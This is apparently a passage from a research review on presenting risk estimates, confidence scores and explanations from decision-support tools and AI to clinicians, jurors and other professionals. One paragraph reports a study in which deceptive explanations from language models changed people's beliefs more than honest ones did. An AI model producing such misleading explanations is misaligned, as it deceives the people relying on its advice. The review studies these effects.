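
Suppose a physician thinks that a needed transfer does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. By the formula, she should transfer any patient whose risk is above 10%. If the tool has a single cut-off of 30%, it will label a patient with a 20% risk "low risk". If she follows the label, she will leave him on the ward without realizing that this goes against her own values. Showing her "20%" would let her act on her own judgment.

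A professional may feel equally responsible whether she sees a probability or only a category label. But Zeiser's account ties ownership to one's own value judgments, so on that account the decision is less hers when she sees only the label.

Scurich makes a similar argument about courts in *The case against categorical risk estimates*. Forensic evaluators often describe an offender as low, medium or high risk, and the instructions for two widely used assessment tools require them to. Scurich argues that these categories conceal a judgment about the costs and benefits of right and wrong predictions, and that this judgment isn't scientific and belongs to the jury. An expert who testifies that a man is "high risk" has already partly decided how much risk the public should tolerate.

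A European Commission document on risk assessment raises the same difficulty outside the courts. It warns that assessors would find it hard to define words for risk without implying judgments about how to manage it, and advises them to keep important numbers in their summaries rather than replace them with words.

But a professional who sees a number may not make the judgment herself. She may never have thought about her threshold, and may treat anything over 50% as high out of habit. And she can own a decision based on a category if she knows the cut-off and agrees with it, perhaps because she helped to set it.

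There is also a case for taking this judgment away from individuals. If each physician applies her own threshold, two patients with a 20% risk may get different treatment depending on who is on duty. A common cut-off makes treatment more consistent but leaves physicians with less of the decision to own.

### Disagreement over what the words mean

Risk categories can make decisions consistent only if people understand them in the same way. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008), 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what words for risk meant. Their descriptions of one group of violent offenders also changed when they compared it with another group. A clinician who calls someone "high risk" may therefore partly mean that the person seems riskier than the last few cases they saw.

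Different words can also convey nearly the same probability. A US military safety standard uses five words for probability, and *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* reports where survey respondents placed such words on a 100-point line. "Frequent" averaged 72 and "probable" 68, the middle word averaged about 40, and "remote" averaged 20 and "improbable" 18. The five words therefore conveyed only about three levels of probability.

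In *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017) tried to give prisons, probation services and other corrections agencies a common language for describing risk and needs. Level I is for people with less than a 5% chance of reoffending within two years, Level III for those with a 30% to 49% chance, and Level V for those who are almost certain to reoffend. The levels also describe people's needs, such as how many problems linked to offending they have. In principle, Level III means the same thing whichever assessment tool produced it.

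Hogan and Olver (2021), in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, compared two tools that predict sexual reoffending, the Static-99R and the VRS-SO, using records of 1,404 men who had been in prison treatment programmes. The tools assigned the same risk level to just over a third of the men.

Part of the reason is that the tools' developers defined the levels differently. Level I means a five-year risk of sexual reoffending of about 2% or less on the Static-99R, but a score in the lowest 5% on the VRS-SO. Both sets of developers built Level III around the middle half of their samples, so it means "typical of men with sexual convictions" rather than a 30% to 49% chance of reoffending. The tools also use different information, so they would probably disagree about some men even if both gave probabilities. The Static-99R relies on a man's record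 and background, while the VRS-SO includes things that can change, such as progress in treatment.

An earlier study that Hogan and Olver describe isolates the effect of the cut-offs better. Researchers applied the five-level system to existing assessments at an outpatient programme for people who had committed sexual violence. This moved 45% of the sample from the lowest of five categories to Level III, although nobody's score changed. Probation officers had referred many of these people for advice on whether to require treatment or increase supervision, so the new label could have had serious consequences.

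### Numbers and categories in experiments with professionals

The most direct recent comparison is *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 51 American oncologists each read descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, they estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss plans for future care. They then saw one sentence of output from an imaginary algorithm and answered again.

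The algorithm's output was a range of months (such as "18 to 24 months"), a category comparing the patient with the oncologist's other patients (such as "an intermediate prognosis"), or both. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a reference value, which they took from a published index and adjusted after consulting specialists.

| Output | Accurate estimates | Change from no output |
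|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | |
| Category | 56.8% | +2.0 points |
| Range of months | 82.3% | +27.4 points |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 points |

The category barely helped, but the test favoured numbers. An oncologist can't work out from "poor compared with your other patients" whether to write four months or eight. The algorithm's range was also always centred on the reference value, so an oncologist who copied it would count as accurate. The results show that oncologists relied on the number when it was right, but they don't establish whether oncologists could recognise an error.

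The oncologists' decisions hardly changed with any format. After seeing the output, they changed 1.3% of their recommendations about planning future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care. They had already recommended planning future care in 82% of cases and palliative care in 70%, so there was limited room for an increase. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the output. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the new estimates may not have crossed the oncologists' own thresholds for acting. For example, a doctor who refers everyone with less than two years to live would refer a patient whether the estimate was five months or ten.

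One question in this experiment comes close to measuring ownership, because it recorded whose reasons the oncologists thought they were using. They named the main reason for each estimate, and after seeing the algorithm's output they chose the algorithm in 19.6% of cases. In the rest, they gave a reason about the patient, such as symptoms or how far the cancer had spread. The published figures don't compare these answers across the formats. The algorithm may also have influenced many of the other estimates, since the oncologists could pick only one main reason.

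Hilton and colleagues gave forensic clinicians numerical probabilities of violence, with or without a word such as "high". Adding the word made no difference to the clinicians' hypothetical decisions. This suggests that a category adds little for professionals who already have the number, but it doesn't show how they would decide with the category alone.

### How jurors read numbers and categories

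Effects on perceived risk have been larger in experiments with potential jurors. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes a 2014 study by Varela and colleagues of 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Participants read about a sexual offender with a Static-99R score of either 1 or 6, then rated how dangerous he was, how likely he was to reoffend and how strictly he should be supervised.

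When the report gave risk as a category, participants saw the man with the higher score as riskier. When it gave the reoffending rate for men with the same score as the offender, they rated the two men almost the same. Nearly all participants expected the offender to reoffend regardless of the report, so they may have dismissed a low rate.

Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 experiment by Batastini and colleagues in which 155 people who had served as jurors in criminal trials listened to an expert's testimony about a defendant. Those who heard only that he was a "medium risk" greatly overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Those who heard a numerical estimate, alone or with a category, gave lower figures that were closer to the expert's.

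The two results are compatible. A category can help people see that one offender is riskier than another and still leave them overestimating the risk of both. A number corrects the overestimate if people pay attention to it, which the jurors in the earlier study apparently did not. In Batastini and colleagues' experiment, though, the format did not affect decisions about sentencing or release. These participants had no training in risk assessment, so forensic psychologists may not share their difficulty with reoffending rates.

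Both experiments also depend on the cut-offs used at the time. Under the five-level system, a Static-99R score of 1 falls in Level III, "average". An evaluator who used that system could no longer describe the lower-scoring man as low-risk, and jurors might see less difference between the two men.

### 10% or 10 in 100

Professionals can judge the same risk differently depending on how it is expressed. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about psychiatric patients who might harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when they read a frequency, such as 10 in 100, than when they read the equivalent probability, 10%. The researchers' explanation is that frequencies evoke more frightening images, because ten violent people are easier to imagine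 than a 10% chance.

The clinicians' own probability estimates were lower when the scale had more options for small probabilities, and brief instruction in making such estimates didn't remove the effect. In judgment-first software, a menu that offers 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% may therefore produce a lower first estimate than one that starts at 10%, and so change how far the professional seems to be from the algorithm.

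The format can also affect decisions, though perhaps not everyone's. In *Communicating Violence Risk*, Monahan and colleagues surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Those who worked in forensic facilities made more cautious decisions when they read "20 out of 100 patients" instead of "20% likely", or when they read a vivid description of the violence. The other psychologists showed neither effect. It's unclear why the workplace should matter so much, and this subgroup difference needs to be replicated before hospitals rely on it.

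The largest difference is between showing a relative risk and showing an absolute one. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication to prevent a cardiovascular death. When the benefit was described as a 50% cut in her risk over ten years, 68% of the doctors said they would take the medication, compared with only 18% when it was described as an increase from 98% to 99% in her chance of avoiding such a death.

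Both descriptions fit the same drug, because a fall in risk from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction. But a doctor who reads only "50%" can't tell whether the risk falls from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. A risk tool that displays "twice the average risk" also omits the absolute risk, so neither a physician nor a designer could compare that figure with an action threshold.

### Showing the number with the cut-off

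Despite these problems, many users prefer categories. In interviews for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, some British general practitioners and people who had experienced depression thought the labels low, medium and high would be enough. One patient said people "glaze over" when they hear percentages. Wynants and colleagues, who generally favour probabilities, accept that categories linked to a recommended action are useful in emergencies, where staff have little time to deliberate. When doctor and patient have time to decide together, a probability lets the patient apply her own threshold.

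A display can include both the probability and the category. The pneumonia tool could show "60% risk; this hospital recommends a review above 30%". The physician could then see how far the patient is from the cut-off and know that the hospital chose it. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment, oncologists who saw both formats were at least as accurate as those who saw only months, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The former jurors who heard a category with a number also avoided the exaggerated estimates made by those who heard the category alone.

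It is unknown whether showing both would increase ownership, but researchers could use cut-offs to study this without relying only on questionnaires. They could first ask physicians to weigh the harms, as Jacobs and colleagues did, and work out each physician's threshold. They could then show each physician either probabilities or categories for patients whose risks fall between that threshold and the tool's cut-off. Suppose a physician would act at 10% and the tool displays "low" below 30%. Her decision about a patient at 20% would show whether she followed her own values or those built into the tool. The researchers could then ask her whether the decision felt like her own.

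## Showing how confident the model is

Designers who add a confidence score to a display hope that professionals will follow high-confidence advice and question the rest. In most experiments that tested this, people followed an AI more when its score was high, but their decisions did not reliably become more accurate. An AI's confidence can also make people surer of their own judgment without improving it.

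### Risk and confidence

"90% confident" describes the model's output, so it only makes sense when that output can be right or wrong, as a diagnosis can. A risk estimate such as "30% chance of sepsis" describes the patient, and it isn't wrong if the patient stays well, because about 70 of every 100 such patients should. A designer could show how unsure the model is about the 30% by giving a range, such as 20% to 40%.

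When there are only two possible answers, a predicted risk also implies a confidence score. If a model gives a 30% chance of sepsis, its best guess is "no sepsis" and its confidence in that guess is 70%. For a predicted risk *p*:

confidence = the larger of p and 1 − p

Patients with risks of 5% and 95% therefore get the same score, 95%. A physician who mistakes the score for the risk could think that a patient with a 5% risk is almost certainly ill.

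Some displays use "confidence" to mean something other than the probability that the model is right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in knee X-rays with an AI's help. The AI's displayed confidence ran from 0%, when it gave the two answers equal probability, to 100%. A 75% probability of arthritis would appear as 50% on this scale. Many readers would take that 50% as the probability that the answer was right, which the model actually put at 75%.

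Like a predicted risk, a confidence score should be calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90% are right. But calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If a model is right in 70% of cases and marks every output 70%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help users decide which outputs to question.

Checking calibration also requires knowing the right answers. Baltay and colleagues took their X-rays from a public collection and had a radiologist and two trainees regrade them. Of 25 knees that the collection labelled healthy, the panel judged 14 doubtful and five arthritic. A score calibrated to the original labels would show how likely the model was to match those labels, which might be quite different from how likely it was to be right.

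### What a score needs in order to help

A confidence score can improve decisions if it is calibrated, the professional reads it correctly, and she has information the model lacks. Professionals can misread even a well-designed score. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore complicated information about uncertainty and treat outputs as simply right or wrong.

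The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a calibrated model reads 100 scans and is 90% confident on 50 of them and 60% confident on the other 50. A physician who always follows it will get 75 right (45 + 30). If she can get 76% of the uncertain scans right on her own, she should follow the model on the confident ones and decide the rest herself, which gives 83 right (45 + 38). A colleague who gets only half of the uncertain scans right would end up with 70 (45 + 25) that way, so she would do better to follow the model every time. The confidence scores show both physicians where the model is less accurate, but not whether they are more accurate than the model on those scans.

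Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI when inspecting Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The doctors tended to be less confident when wrong advice led them to make a wrong change, and many of these cases were also difficult for the AI. Showing them a low confidence score from the AI might have made them more cautious, but they would still have needed a better way to decide.

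### An early test of confidence scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested the effect of showing a model's confidence on 72 crowd workers, who predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The scores closely matched the model's actual accuracy.

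When participants could not see the AI's confidence scores, they switched to its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they could see the scores, they switched significantly more often if the AI's confidence was above 80%, while lower scores made little difference. The scores therefore improved the calibration of trust, meaning participants relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right.

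Participants' final accuracy did not improve. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Like the second physician in the example, they had no advantage on the cases where the model was unsure. When the model was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so there were few errors for the confidence scores to correct.

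Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model but not from them. This made no clear difference, but the advantage was small because the model was only one percentage point less accurate without this information. With only 36 people on each side of the main comparison, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the scores.

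### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

Professionals are more likely than crowd workers to have information the model lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI analysed only the X-ray. It gave a probability for each finding but no separate confidence score. Probabilities near 0% or 100% indicate confidence, and those near 50% indicate uncertainty.

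The researchers used the average view of five chest specialists as the right answer. Most of the radiologists read each patient once, but 68 read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimates changed.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

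The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. The drop in accuracy suggests that the radiologists did not simply fall back on their own judgment when the AI was unsure.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the two sources. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

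final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

The AI's evidence is the difference, in log-odds, between its prediction and how common the finding is. Suppose 10% of patients have the finding, the radiologist's estimate is 10% and the AI's is 40%. The formula gives a final estimate of about 19%, but she would reach 40% if she gave both sources full weight. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

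But 40% would be right only if the two sources were independent, and the radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray. She may have already noticed a faint shadow and decided it was harmless. If the AI's 40% comes from the same shadow, it adds little to what she knows, so she should hardly change her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

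Underweighting the AI's advice can't alone explain why the AI made some decisions worse, because a professional who adjusts her judgment too little in the right direction still benefits. Counting the same evidence twice can move her judgment in the wrong direction. To avoid that, she would need to know how much the AI's output adds to what she has already seen, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

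The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a reanalysis of their data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

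Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also seem to have given an AI too little weight. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384).

### When scores invite disagreement and when they discourage it

Low confidence scores seem to make clinicians more willing to disagree with the AI. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images. When the AI's confidence score was below 90%, clinicians' agreement with it was 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no score. They also trusted it less and took longer. The difference in agreement is small, and the images with low scores may simply have been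 harder to diagnose.

Confidence scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial rise in trust. The paper also reports that high scores reduced accuracy, but the estimated fall was only 1.5 percentage points and its p-value looks mismatched. This result is therefore weak evidence that confident advice misled the clinicians.

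Better evidence about misleading confidence scores comes from a task that needs no professional training. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

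| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Participants gained most from the calibrated AI. The rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The rate of disuse (rejecting right advice) was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI realised that its confidence scores were too high.

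In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, and they misused the overconfident AI less. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their accuracy was not significantly better.

Even a calibrated confidence score can discourage professionals from looking for errors. Suppose a model gives 800 outputs a score of 95% and 200 a score of 60%. About 40 of the first group and 80 of the second will be wrong. Professionals who check only the low-scoring outputs will examine a fifth of the cases and could find two thirds of the errors. This is efficient, but it misses the remaining third, which are in the outputs they are likely to accept because of their high scores.

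Experts can also accept wrong outputs even when they can see the model's uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed uncertainty scores. The AI was wrong for 30 of their responses, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of them. Its uncertainty was low in half of the 30. The experts always saw the scores, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted more errors without them.

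People don't always respond much to confidence, either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. A hospital could also withhold advice when the model's confidence is low, but professionals would then have no output to question.

### When a language model puts its confidence into words

A language model can express its confidence in words, such as "probably pneumonia", or as a number. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes work on calibrating the confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, that models state when answering questions about medical images. Researchers could check words similarly by collecting 100 answers that include "probably" and counting how many are right. Even if the model used the word consistently, physicians might interpret it differently, as forensic clinicians did with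 words for risk.

Fluent answers can also sound more certain than they should. German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said language models seemed highly certain and showed their limits only when challenged. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* had a similar complaint about diagnostic AI: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

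How professionals respond to these hedges remains uncertain. A useful experiment would give them the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, with "probably", with "70% confident" or with no qualification. It should record how sure they are of their own decisions as well as whether they follow the advice.

### Borrowed confidence

An AI's confidence can affect how sure people feel even when they answer before seeing its advice. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 American crowd workers predict incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. In the second round, participants answered each question and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's advice. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%.

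During the second round, participants' average confidence moved towards 80%, and it stayed closer to 80% in the third round, without the AI. Their own accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their self-assessment less accurate. More accurate participants had been slightly more confident than others in the first round, but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later rounds.

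The experiment had no group that completed all three rounds without the AI, so practice may explain part of the change. People with unusually high or low ratings in one round also tend to be closer to the middle in the next, which may explain part of it too. But the shift was weaker among participants who learned after each question whether they were right. A hospital that displays confidence scores could similarly tell professionals how accurate their unaided judgments are.

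Some of this borrowing is reasonable. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants' average confidence in their final decisions differed from the AI's by 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. Someone who adopts a prediction from an AI that is right 80% of the time has good reason to be about 80% confident in it, but this doesn't justify more confidence in the predictions she later makes without the AI.

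A confident AI could discourage people from disagreeing with it on one case, and the confidence they pick up from it could then make them less willing to take good advice on the next. In the adviser groups, participants whose confidence matched their accuracy less well rejected more of the AI's correct predictions, though they also accepted fewer wrong ones. Li and colleagues think these participants' raised confidence made them stick to their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support, since each one-point rise in people's initial confidence went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with their answer.

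Professionals also become more confident with AI, even when it shows no confidence score. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay on X-rays, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with an AI that marked suspicious areas. Confidence rose in all three groups, but accuracy improved significantly only among the students. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics also became more confident with AI without becoming significantly more accurate.

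Rereading a case may in itself make people more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology trainees reassess mammograms while they could see an AI's output and their own earlier answers. The trainees changed their confidence in 19% of readings but their classification in only 10%, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. No group reread the mammograms without the AI, so its output may not explain all of the change.

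These studies did not measure ownership, but they suggest how a professional could become more confident in a decision without owning it more. The physician treating the man with pneumonia may be fairly sure that he needs intensive care, then become very sure when the model agrees with 95% confidence. If the model is calibrated, she has better grounds for expecting to be right, but she has learned nothing more about the patient and may be unable to give any further reason for the transfer. If the model is overconfident, or relies on the same ambiguous blood result as she does, even her extra confidence may be unjustified. One of the German trainees worried that agreement from AI could create "a false sense of security".

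Researchers could check whether a physician's confidence comes from the model by asking how confident she is, and why, before and after she sees the model's score. If her confidence rises but her reasons about the patient stay the same, the increase probably came from the model.

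## Explanations and the acceptance of right and wrong advice

In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong. Designers hope explanations will help professionals catch a model's errors by giving them reasons to examine, whereas a low confidence score indicates only that an answer may be wrong. Explanations may help people catch errors when they can test the reasons against material in front of them, but the best evidence for this comes from logic questions, not professional work. The experiments mainly measured accuracy and reliance, not whether people felt that a decision was their own.

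### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image region | A box around a cloudy area on a chest X-ray | Why the area suggests pneumonia and not something else |
| Feature weights | Fast breathing adds 25 points to a patient's risk | Whether fast breathing deserves that much weight |
| Similar past cases | Earlier X-rays with the same diagnosis | Which similarities matter |
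| Written rationale | A paragraph on why a patient should take atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug | Whether the model used those reasons |

In some systems, the feature weights add up to the model's estimate. For the man with pneumonia, a model might start from an average risk of 20%, add 25 points for fast breathing and 20 for low blood pressure, and subtract 5 for a normal white cell count, which gives 60%. These weights describe how the model behaves. They don't show that his fast breathing will make him worse, or that the model is right to give it so much weight.

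A language model writes a rationale the same way it writes an answer, by predicting likely text. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such rationales as plausible stories that fit the output, not as accounts of how the model reached it. A rationale can still be useful if its reasons are good. For example, a physician can judge an argument for atorvastatin on its merits, even if it has nothing to do with how the model chose the drug.

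### When a reader can check the reasons

To be useful, an explanation has to take less effort to check than the case would take to solve from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, and people tended to accept the AI's decision without doing either.

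An AI's explanation may save the reader little work. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included the case of a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago. His LDL cholesterol is 2.9 and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are 5.9. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides, 30%. In its explanation, the AI repeated his blood results, called both abnormal, and argued that statins such as atorvastatin should come first in a patient at such high risk.

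A medical student can confirm the blood results in seconds, but the results don't show which drug is right. That depends on whether a statin should come first, and a student who can judge that could probably have answered without the AI.

Wrong answers must also come with visibly worse reasons than right ones. Suppose 73 of an AI's 100 answers are right, and its reasons are convincing for 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. About 66 right answers and 8 wrong ones will then have convincing reasons, so a reader who finds the reasons for an answer convincing can be 89% sure it is right. If the reasons are convincing for 90% of the wrong answers too, she should be only 73% sure, the same as before she read them.

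Wrong advice can come with convincing explanations. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*). But explanations generated to mislead may use different arguments from those that accompany ordinary errors, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing ordinary errors are.

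### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna and colleagues studied ordinary errors in advice with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China. Each student chose drugs for 15 patients described in questions from a medical exam bank, each with five options and one right answer. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that answered 73.4% of the bank's questions correctly. The students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions.

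For each patient, the students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They predicted how much surer the AI's advice would make them, then saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. About half the students saw explanations with the advice. The experiment was therefore judgment-first, so any effect of the explanations came after students had committed to an answer.

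With explanations, the average share of points on the right drug rose from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and fell from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. The table divides these results by whether the student had first favoured the right drug.

| First answer | Advice | Final points on the right drug, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
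| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students correct their mistakes but also led them to abandon right answers. Advice had a large effect even without an explanation. Students who had favoured the right drug gave it only 35.7% of their points after seeing unexplained wrong advice, and adding an explanation lowered that share by another 14 points.

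The AI was right often enough for explanations to raise accuracy by 3.3 points overall. From the gain of 6.3 points and the loss of 4.9, we calculate that explanations would do more good than harm as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. The exact sizes are less certain than they look, because an earlier draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave the gain as 4.3 points and the loss as 4.6.

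### Reading a good explanation as evidence

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. It can be written in terms of odds, the probability that the recommended drug is right divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after advice = odds before × 4 × accuracy / (1 − accuracy) × persuasiveness

The 4 is there because the model assumes that an AI that makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs. With no explanation, persuasiveness is 1 and the formula is the standard rule for combining evidence (Bayes' rule). With an explanation:

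persuasiveness = e^(λq)

Here *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how strongly the reader responds to that. The reader therefore treats a better-sounding explanation as extra evidence that the AI is right.

That would be reasonable if right answers came with better explanations. But a language model generates its explanation from the case and its own answer, with no information about whether that answer is right. Khanna and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is the same on average for right and wrong advice. They contrast this with people, who often give the listener a clue by hesitating or hedging when unsure. If the assumption is correct, an explanation pushes the reader towards the AI's choice by the same factor whether that choice is right or wrong.

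The researchers measured how far students trusted the AI by using the standard rule in reverse. A student who first gives atorvastatin a 30% chance and treats the AI as 73% accurate should raise that chance to 82% after the AI recommends it. If she raises it to 93%, she is treating the AI as about 88% accurate.

| Advice | True accuracy of the AI | Accuracy implied by students' answers, no explanation | With explanation |
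|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73% | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 73% | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students already overestimated the AI's accuracy by 10.9 points without an explanation, which accounts for most of their excess trust when the AI was right. The explanation added 4.3 points. The 88.2% isn't clearly a mistake, because a student who recognises a sound argument should trust that answer more than the AI's average answer. The 79.2% is more worrying, because students should have trusted the wrong answers less than average, but with an explanation they trusted them more.

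Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their evidence is that explanations increased the movement in students' estimates more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students' initial estimates often already agreed with the right advice, so they had less room to move towards it. In the table, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice is about 8 points without explanations and 9 with them. A fairer conclusion is that explanations increased trust in both kinds of advice and hardly affected students' ability to tell them apart.

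Explanations did harm when the AI was wrong, even if students saw probabilities. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. When the AI's first choice was wrong, explanations cut the share of points students put on the right drug from 10.4% to 7.3% for a single recommendation, and from 18.2% to 11.6% for two drugs with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues say that probabilities made the harm worse, but the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities still did better than the others when the AI was wrong, with or without an explanation, possibly because the AI's second choice was sometimes the right drug.

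### Reasons for rejecting a new idea

Professionals often have to make judgments that cannot be checked against a correct answer. Lane and colleagues studied one such judgment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They recruited 72 experts connected with the organisation and 156 screeners from its wider community to decide which of 48 real submissions to a 2024 competition on health equity should go on to the next round.

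The researchers compared decisions made with no AI, with only a "pass" or "fail" verdict from GPT-4, and with a verdict plus a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions. Screeners with either form of AI support were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without AI.

Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no clear difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended failure on an objective criterion, which a screener could settle by checking facts. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

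This is what we would expect if people can resist a rationale only when they can check it. A screener can check a factual objection against the application, but if the objection is that an idea isn't promising enough, she has only her own opinion to weigh against a fluent argument. Records of screeners' mouse clicks are also consistent with this. When GPT-4 recommended failing an application on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

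Rationales did not improve the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports on 3,002 decisions. Screeners did better with either form of AI than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare verdicts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the 2026 version, the researchers found that bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with rationales did not. Rationales made screeners more likely to reject submissions that an expert panel would have put through.

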